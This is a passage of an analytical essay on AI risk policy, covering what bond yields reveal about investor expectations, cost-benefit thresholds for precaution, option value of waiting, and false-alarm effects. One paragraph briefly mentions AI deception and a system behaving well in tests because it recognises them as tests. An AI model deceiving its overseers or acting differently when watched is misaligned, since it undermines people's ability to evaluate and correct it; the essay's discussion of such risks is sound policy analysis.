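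Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI's abilities are growing quickly. A responsible sceptic, in his view, doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that no machine can match human abilities. His first reason for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He therefore doubts that change will be as fast or as large as people alarmed about AI expect, though he agrees with them about its direction.

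Whether the press gives AI too little weight depends partly on timing. If AI has the effects that alarmed observers predict, but in 30 years instead of three, a newspaper that treats it as a passing fad is making a serious mistake, and so is one that tells readers to expect upheaval within months. The argument that transformative technologies are rare is also weaker than it was in 2022, because AI has since done several things that forecasters had considered very unlikely.

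### Why interest rates should reveal what investors expect

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so many economists trust prices more than polls or newspapers. The most developed argument uses the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. A standard formula for it is

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The term θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

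If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. With θ = 1, a 20% chance that growth rises from 2% to 10% raises expected growth by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 points, and the interest rate rises by the same amount. Expecting human extinction has a similar effect through ρ, because people have less reason to save if they might not live to use the money. Hubinger's 10% chance within a decade is about 1% a year, so it would add about one point to the interest rate if investors shared his view.

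Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an online essay in January 2023. If investors were certain that AI would lift growth from 2% to 30% a year, real interest rates should rise from about 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022 the real rate on both ten-year and 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. The three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were making an enormous mistake.

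The economists preferred bonds to shares because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. AI might raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless. In their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner is more indirect. In Malawi, for example, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people responded by saving more and spending more on education.

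### How much a small chance adds

The figure of 1.6 points assumes that investors simply average the possible growth rates. In practice, slow-growth outcomes count for more, because people value an extra dollar most when they are poor. With θ = 1 again and ρ set aside, a promise of one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years is worth 55 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and 6 cents if it jumps to 10% at once and stays there. With a 20% chance of the jump, the promise is worth 45 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 2.7%. The chance of fast growth therefore adds only 0.7 points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond, compared with about 1.2 points on a ten-year bond.

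Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than the simple formula suggests, but they are still strong evidence that investors are not confident it will arrive.

Chow and colleagues discuss other ways the link could fail. If AI creates desirable new products, people might value extra money as much as before, even though they are richer. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Even if these objections hold, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

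Another objection concerns investors' incentives. Chow and colleagues relied on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect what investors know, because anyone who knew better could profit by trading. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors can't expect to get rich by betting on an early arrival, because the bet ties up their money until they are either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. This is convincing if AI arrives without warning, but if other investors change their minds a few years earlier, real rates will rise while money is still useful, and anyone who bet on the rise will profit.

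### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Economists can also watch how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields on US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

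Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, a change this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 days either side of each date, and 13% of the time in the 30-day window.

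They then divided the releases using Metaculus, where forecasters predict when a general AI system will arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, which seemed to bring good news about the pace of AI. This pattern is harder to dismiss as luck, since random dates matched it less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The S&P 500 index and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed no such pattern.

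The direction is the opposite of what the formula predicts if investors expect AI to bring fast growth. On the simplest reading, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would then have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were putting so much money into AI.

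Several other explanations fit the fall in yields. Good news about AI may benefit people who own shares while leaving the typical buyer of safe bonds worse off. The gains may also go to rich households that save most of their income and put some of the savings into bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that investors are lowering their growth expectations. Andrews and Farboodi, drawing on their research, suggest that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The investment firm PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, suggests that this effect and extra saving by worried people could lower interest rates for some years, even if AI raises growth later.

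Other models predict large increases in interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over workers' jobs and that each household's share of the resulting income will depend on its wealth when this happens. In his model, expecting such a change raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth has no such effect. Real rates have been far below 10%, so investors either don't expect such AI soon or don't expect wealth to matter in this way.

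Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when companies release closed models, which stay on the companies' own computers, and rise when companies release open models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample includes only companies that release closed models, so their figures may overstate AI's total effect on yields.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarised the first version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, in one word, "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. Their evidence supports this modest claim better than any claim about what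 investors think AI will do.

### Real yields in November 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their essay. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (aktiencheck, *US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). A year earlier the yield was 1.843% (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). Most of the increase came after 27 February 2026, when the market yield touched 1.72%, its low for the first half of the year (Convextrade, *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that real yields account for most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields between late February and late September, so investors were not just demanding compensation for higher expected inflation.

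Higher real yields have more ordinary causes than a new belief among investors in transformative AI. aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that American consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and that in late November investors saw a 95% chance that the Fed would raise interest rates in December. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, it pushes up real yields even if no one expects faster growth.

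The Federal Reserve has less influence on 30-year bonds, but their real yield has also risen, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.19% on 23 November 2026. For AI to explain the whole increase, with θ = 1, investors would have to believe there was about a 42% chance that growth was about to jump to 10% and stay there. Hardly anyone thinks investors believe this, so most of the rise probably has other causes. Real yields were also higher in January 2000, long before modern AI, when the ten-year yield reached 4.41%.

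Real yields of about 3% show that most investors don't expect AI to produce explosive growth or human extinction within a few years. If they did, yields should be many times higher. Smaller probabilities are much harder to detect. A 5% chance that growth jumps to 10% would add about 0.3 percentage points to a ten-year real yield. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the yield rose by about that much in ten days in November, from 2.63% to 2.92%. Bond prices therefore can't show whether investors give such a jump a 5% chance or none.

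## Which mistake costs more, reacting too little or too much?

A 5% chance of an AI upheaval can be enough reason for a government to act early.

### How likely does the danger have to be?

Suppose a protective measure costs C whether or not the danger is real. Without it, a loss of size L will occur with probability p, and the measure would avert a share e of that loss. On average the measure saves p × e × L, so it is worth taking if

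p × e × L > C

If a measure costs 1 and would avert a fifth of a loss of 100, its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the probability of that loss is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%.

With these numbers, reacting too little is by far the worse mistake. Taking an unneeded measure wastes 1, while failing to act against a real danger saves 1 but forfeits 20, a net loss of 19. But if the measure would avert only 2% of the loss, failing to act forfeits 2 to save 1, so either mistake loses 1. The measure is then worth taking only if the danger is more likely than not.

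| Case | C | L | e | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 5% |
| More effective measure | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Barely effective measure | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Cheap measure | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Expensive measure | 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Very expensive measure | 25 | 100 | 0.2 | Never worth it |
| Loss ten times larger | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

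People can therefore agree about the danger and disagree about policy. If two officials both put p at 10%, the one who thinks a licensing law would avert a fifth of the loss should support it, and the one who thinks it would avert a fiftieth should oppose it. This may help explain why AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level disaster was 10% in the December 2024 survey, split evenly between wanting faster and slower progress. Conversely, someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both accept the cheap measure in the table, which could be a duty to report accidents.

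The share e can also be negative. A rule that left two companies in control of powerful AI might make an accident less likely but an abuse of power more likely. If the second effect were larger, the rule would be harmful even if it cost nothing.

### Losses that can't be undone

Advocates of precaution put most weight on L. A mistake that loses society 1 unit a year causes a total loss of about 5 units if people correct it after five years. If they can never correct it, the total is about 50 units, with future losses discounted by 2% a year. Human extinction is the clearest example of a permanent loss, but a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would be another.

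Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades through the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". A group of scientists, officials and activists wrote the much stronger Wingspread Declaration in 1998. It covers any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the Rio wording would support cost-effective safeguards before anyone had proved the danger, while the Wingspread wording would require a company to show that a model was safe before building it.

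A third version applies only to catastrophes and uses a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that following this rule is reasonable when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they cannot accept. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined catastrophe could justify using the rule.

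Supporters of a halt to superintelligence can make a fair case that the first and third conditions are met. The second is harder to meet, because a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what advanced AI could do.

### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the best-known attack on that principle, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks. A government required to avoid every step that might cause harm would be forbidden both to act and to do nothing.

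A rule against creating risks forbids both releasing and withholding an AI that finds security flaws. Releasing it might help criminals break into hospitals, but without it, hospitals might be unable to find the flaws before criminals do.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a harm from a new drug upsets them more than a cure that never appears. They trust nature too much and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also miss the side effects of regulation.

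At least one of these biases favours too little caution about AI. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so if people judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, they will probably worry too little about this one. Sunstein notes that people also worry too little about heat waves, which get far less attention than plane crashes.

He also limits his objection to the strong version. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he distinguishes this from the weak version, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. He accepts that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism, and compares this to insurance. He later defended a precautionary principle limited to catastrophic harm.

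Limiting the principle to catastrophes avoids paralysis as long as only one option could be catastrophic. Delaying a model's release by two years is a nuisance, so accepting the delay to avoid a risk of extinction is an easy choice. The choice is harder for someone who believes that an American pause would let China build superintelligence first and dominate the world permanently. Both options then carry an irreversible risk, and this person has to estimate which catastrophe is more likely and how much a pause would change, as in the threshold calculation.

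### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L has no upper limit, even a tiny probability can justify almost anything. Suppose humanity's future could contain 10 million billion lives, and someone claims that a ban has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it. The ban would then save an expected 10 million lives, so it would seem better than nearly anything else a government could do, even if its advocate had made up the probability. An opponent could just as easily make up a one-in-a-billion chance that the ban would doom humanity. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

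One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and someone can always split one risk into many that fall below it. Another is to cap L.

Much of the argument over AI doesn't depend on such numbers. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Neither that 1% nor the 10% that the median AI researcher gave is a minuscule probability. The objection does apply to people who think the chance is one in a million but still want drastic measures because trillions of people might live later. It also applies to small measures, because a law may reduce even a large risk by only a tiny amount.

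Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject all probability estimates of AI catastrophe, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if more research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of nuclear war is different because no measurement today can reveal whether one will happen.

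Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system works against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, among the speculative risks. They argue that a robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" too literally might steal them, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it control of something important. This is a good answer to fears about overly literal machines, but a weaker one to the fear that a system might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve.

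A speculative risk can still be high enough to justify action. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike would justify planning an evacuation, even though astronomers might soon rule the strike out. But the more speculative a risk is, the stronger the case for funding research first, if there is time.

### The price of delay

Critics of early restrictions point to benefits that people would lose. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI led to treatments that prevented one death in 20, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths. A one-year pause would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points, since 0.04% of 8 billion people is also about 3 million. If AI could prevent every death, the pause would have to lower the chance by more than 0.75 points. These figures count lives, not years of life, and many of the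 people saved by new treatments would be old.

Nick Bostrom, who gave early warnings about superintelligence, has also made a case for accepting the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone with 40 years left who could live for 400 with superintelligence would raise their life expectancy by accepting any chance of immediate death below 90%, because a 10% chance of living 400 years averages out to 40. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly towards superintelligence, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

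The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. For someone who also cares about future generations, extinction would be a far greater loss than 40 years. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only people alive now is the correct ethical view, only that it might be part of a more plausible one. He also accepted that ordinary people care about things his calculation omits, such as their children's happiness. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom, another prominent writer on AI risk, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects even though he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts; he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

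### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by g a year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

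If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of death, and v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is 6, then another year of AI brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% × 6), so society should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying, and society should stop when v reaches 10, where the expected loss equals the gain.

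How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so v grows with the natural logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 then means multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is about 67%, so society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

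Small changes to the assumptions greatly change the answer. If the yearly risk is 2%, another year brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so society should shut the AI down immediately. If the risk is still 1% but extra money loses its value faster as people get richer (θ = 2 in the interest-rate formula, where the logarithmic case is θ = 1), society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached about 4%.

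In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. With θ = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because extra money eventually adds almost nothing to wellbeing. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, they should accept up to 29% for 10% growth, because longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. The case for taking risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

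The model also suggests why people with different incomes might disagree. A poor person gains more from extra consumption and has more reason to gamble than someone already comfortable. Yet the companies and governments making the decisions are mostly in rich countries.

Jones calls the risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter. The model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. It also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than is optimal in the model.

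### Extraordinary interventions

Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the other two terms in the threshold, the cost of restrictions and how well they work. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepted their view that AI would change the job market slowly, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies could release.

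They use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm, not harm that has already occurred. It is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releasing models burdens the developer and every honest user, not just the criminal.
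- It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention doesn't have to meet all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing of models before release is near the mild end. A presidential order banning models that anyone can download would meet all three.

They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to limit dangerous AI to a few holders. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent constraint and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to prevent this would have to restrict downloadable models, then online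 access to capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such controls how far they would go.

The comparison with uranium is partly unfair, because advanced chips are also very hard to make and training a leading model takes many of them. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, unlike uranium. Controls on chips might therefore slow the creation of dangerous models but do little once one has leaked.

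The essay's historical examples concern information and software. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The early encryption rules would have done great damage if they had lasted. However, the worst plausible result of unrestricted encryption was more successful crime, so we can infer little from this case about technologies that might kill millions.

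Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. For cybersecurity, they recommend paying people who report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker needs supplies and practical skill as well as information. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

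They point out that software for finding security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years. Although anyone could download it, it mostly helped defenders. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They also concede that their theory of slow diffusion doesn't cover attackers, because attackers don't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works.

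Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation has a high C and a low e, and that resilience has a lower C and a higher e. The main weakness of resilience is that governments may not build it. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the federal government's record as underwhelming. A plan that would avert half the loss if governments carried it out in full would avert only 5% if they did a tenth of it. In that case, a restriction that works for six months may be worth more than its critics think, provided defenders use the time to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders such a head start.

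Resilience is also less reassuring against superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their original essay that concentrated power and uncontrollable AI call for opposite policies. Spreading AI widely guards against the concentration of power but might release a system nobody can control, while keeping it in few hands lowers that risk but concentrates power. They therefore doubt a compromise would work. Their preference for resilience makes sense if misuse by people is the main danger, but someone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to choose differently.

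### Nuclear power

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power as a warning about rules that outlast the fears behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the common view that a public backlash over safety severely limited nuclear power's potential. Burning coal instead has killed many people through air pollution. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself, because people used less heating in cold weather.

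It is less clear how much of the damage regulation caused. American utilities began cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. In a 2020 study of American reactor construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect expenses, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

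Supporters of regulation can also argue that strict rules are one reason serious nuclear accidents have been rare. Without those rules, a worse accident might have turned the public against nuclear power even sooner. Similarly, modest early regulation of AI might protect the industry by preventing a disaster that could lead to a sweeping ban.

The Japanese case is the better lesson for AI policy because it lets us compare a shutdown with what replaced it. For example, a country that stops using AI to read medical scans has to count the errors made by the overworked doctors who take over.

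### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

An unnecessary measure may do further damage if it makes people stop believing warnings. Suppose a second possible danger follows the first, with the same costs and a 10% chance of occurring. Responding to it would save 2 on average and cost 1, for a net gain of 1. If a false alarm now would make everyone ignore the second warning and so lose that gain, the threshold for acting on the first danger rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

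Tornado warnings are the best evidence on whether people react this way, because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster, Spann, who has no doubt that false alarms led to deaths in the 2011 tornadoes. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false.

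Death counts don't show what people did after a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or warning and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to take shelter. In the statistical model, the odds that a resident would shelter rather than do nothing were about 39% lower in a county whose false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher.

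The residents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had a rate above 50%. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how false alarms make people complacent if they don't notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Only 11% of the people sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

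A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States surveyed in 2016. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But most of these counties had very high rates, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The survey may therefore be weak evidence about what happens when false alarms go from rare to common.

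Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues report that American forecasters have issued fewer false alarms since 2012, but have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given people less notice. Another study in their review found that missed tornadoes reduce trust in forecasters too. A warning that is wrong three times out of four can still be good policy if people respond by spending half an hour in a basement. Stopping AI development for a year is a much bigger sacrifice, so it needs better evidence.

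It is unclear whether the findings apply to AI. People in tornado country hear many similar warnings and soon learn whether each was right. Warnings about AI cover a range of dangers and often come without a date for the harm. They may also prompt precautions that prevent the harm, and it can then be hard to tell whether those precautions were needed.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reaction is too little or too much. In February 2019 the company announced a model that could continue a text in plausible English. It published a small version and withheld the full one, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its claims. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said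 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it described a possible misuse and presented the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models. It did not predict a catastrophe, but people who distrust AI warnings often cite the episode as a false alarm because GPT-2 now looks feeble. The lack of known misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay helped, or that nobody was looking in the right places. The delay could not have helped for long, because by August two young computer scientists from Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing.

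The restriction also did little harm. Outside researchers waited nine months for the full model, and OpenAI could end the restriction by uploading a file. If a government had responded to the same fear with a licensing law, it would have had to pass another law to undo the first.

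## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

If a government can still act next year, it can wait before deciding whether to take a measure. The rule that a measure is worth taking if its expected benefit, p × e × L, exceeds its cost, C, leaves out this option. Waiting may reveal whether the measure is necessary, but the danger may grow in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

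Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) worked out the value of delaying an irreversible decision when people expect to learn more about its consequences. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land. Henry's example, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, was a motorway through the forests around Paris.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a dam that would flood a valley. Building now brings a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second period, the dam brings a gain of 10 with 60% probability, or a loss of 10 with 40% probability if the valley turns out to contain valuable species. If nobody expects to learn anything, building now is worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 on average and building later is worth 2, so the developer should build now. But if biologists will find out before the second period whether the valley contains valuable species, waiting is worth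 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the developer will build only if it doesn't. This is 4 more than waiting is worth without that information, and the difference is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

A planner who works only with today's averages will therefore flood too many valleys. An irreversible step can still be the better choice. If the first-period gain were 5 instead of 1, building now would be worth 7 and waiting would still be worth 6. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that waiting has no benefit if further study can't reduce the uncertainty.

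The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone develops the land from information that only development can provide. Biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field contains oil. In the second case, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. OpenAI has long defended releasing its models gradually on similar grounds, saying that society discovers their problems by using them. This argument supports a limited release rather than full deployment, and it is weaker for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory before release.

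### Which step is harder to undo?

Option value supports caution about both deploying a technology and regulating it. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how the two can conflict. In its example, a society can eliminate a pollutant for $2 billion, which it can't get back. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, because the average benefit is $2.5 billion. Yet waiting ten years, and then acting only if the harm is $30, is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage is harder to undo, acting now is better by $162 million.

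Pindyck also widens the range of possible harm to $0 or $40, which leaves the average unchanged. With the original 2% decay, waiting is then better by $506 million. A government that has waited will act in the bad case anyway, so the wider range only changes how much it gains from having waited in the good case. Great uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait, but only if late action still works.

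For AI, the answer depends on the step. Once a company lets anyone download a model, nobody can recall the copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though this gets harder as hospitals and banks come to rely on it.

Laws can be hard to undo too. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the same theory to regulation and notes that governments rarely repeal rules. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI would permanently expand government power, because each new technology with dangerous uses would bring demands for more. They recall that dynamite terrorism helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers. Their example of encryption suggests that controls can be temporary, though lifting them took years.

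### A choice over two periods

The threshold rule needs one more quantity to cover waiting. Let e′ be the share of the loss that the measure averts if the government adopts it late, and assume for now that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. Acting now gains p × e × L − C on average. Waiting gains p × (e′ × L − C), because the government pays for the measure only if the danger is real. Waiting is therefore better if

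p × (e − e′) × L < (1 − p) × C

The left side is the protection lost through delay, and the right side is the money saved when there was no danger. With p = 0.1, e = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 1, waiting is better if e′ is 0.15, since 0.5 is less than 0.9. It is worse if e′ is 0.05, since 1.5 is more than 0.9. The two choices are equal when e′ is 0.11, so in this example it is better for a government to wait if late action is more than about 55% as effective as early action.

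The table shows the average gain from each choice compared with doing nothing. In every row except the second, e′ is 0.15.

| Case | Act now | Wait for evidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.0 | 1.4 | Wait |
| Late action much weaker (e′ = 0.05) | 1.0 | 0.4 | Act now |
| Loss ten times larger (L = 1,000) | 19 | 14.9 | Act now |
| Cheap measure (C = 0.1) | 1.9 | 1.49 | Act now |
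| Expensive measure (C = 10) | −8 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Waiting reveals only half of real dangers | 1.0 | 0.7 | Act now |

A government facing a single danger may have good reason to adopt a cheap measure now and hold back an expensive one. The expensive measure in the table would not be worth adopting for a 10% chance of danger, but the government would do well to have it ready in case the danger proves real.

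A measure that the government can partly undo is also easier to justify early. Pindyck considers a policy whose cost society can partly recover by repealing it. If the government in the starting example could recover half the cost after learning that there was no danger, acting now would gain 1.45, slightly more than waiting would. A law with an expiry date might work this way, although companies wouldn't recover the money they had spent complying with it.

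### If waiting doesn't reveal the truth

The last row of the table drops the assumption that waiting always reveals a real danger. In the starting example, waiting is better only if evidence appears in time in at least 71% of the cases where the danger is real.

Evidence can also point to a danger that doesn't exist. Suppose it reveals 80% of real dangers but also wrongly indicates danger in 20% of harmless cases. That would be fairly accurate for a test of something as poorly understood as advanced AI, but in this example waiting would still gain only 0.94, slightly less than acting now.

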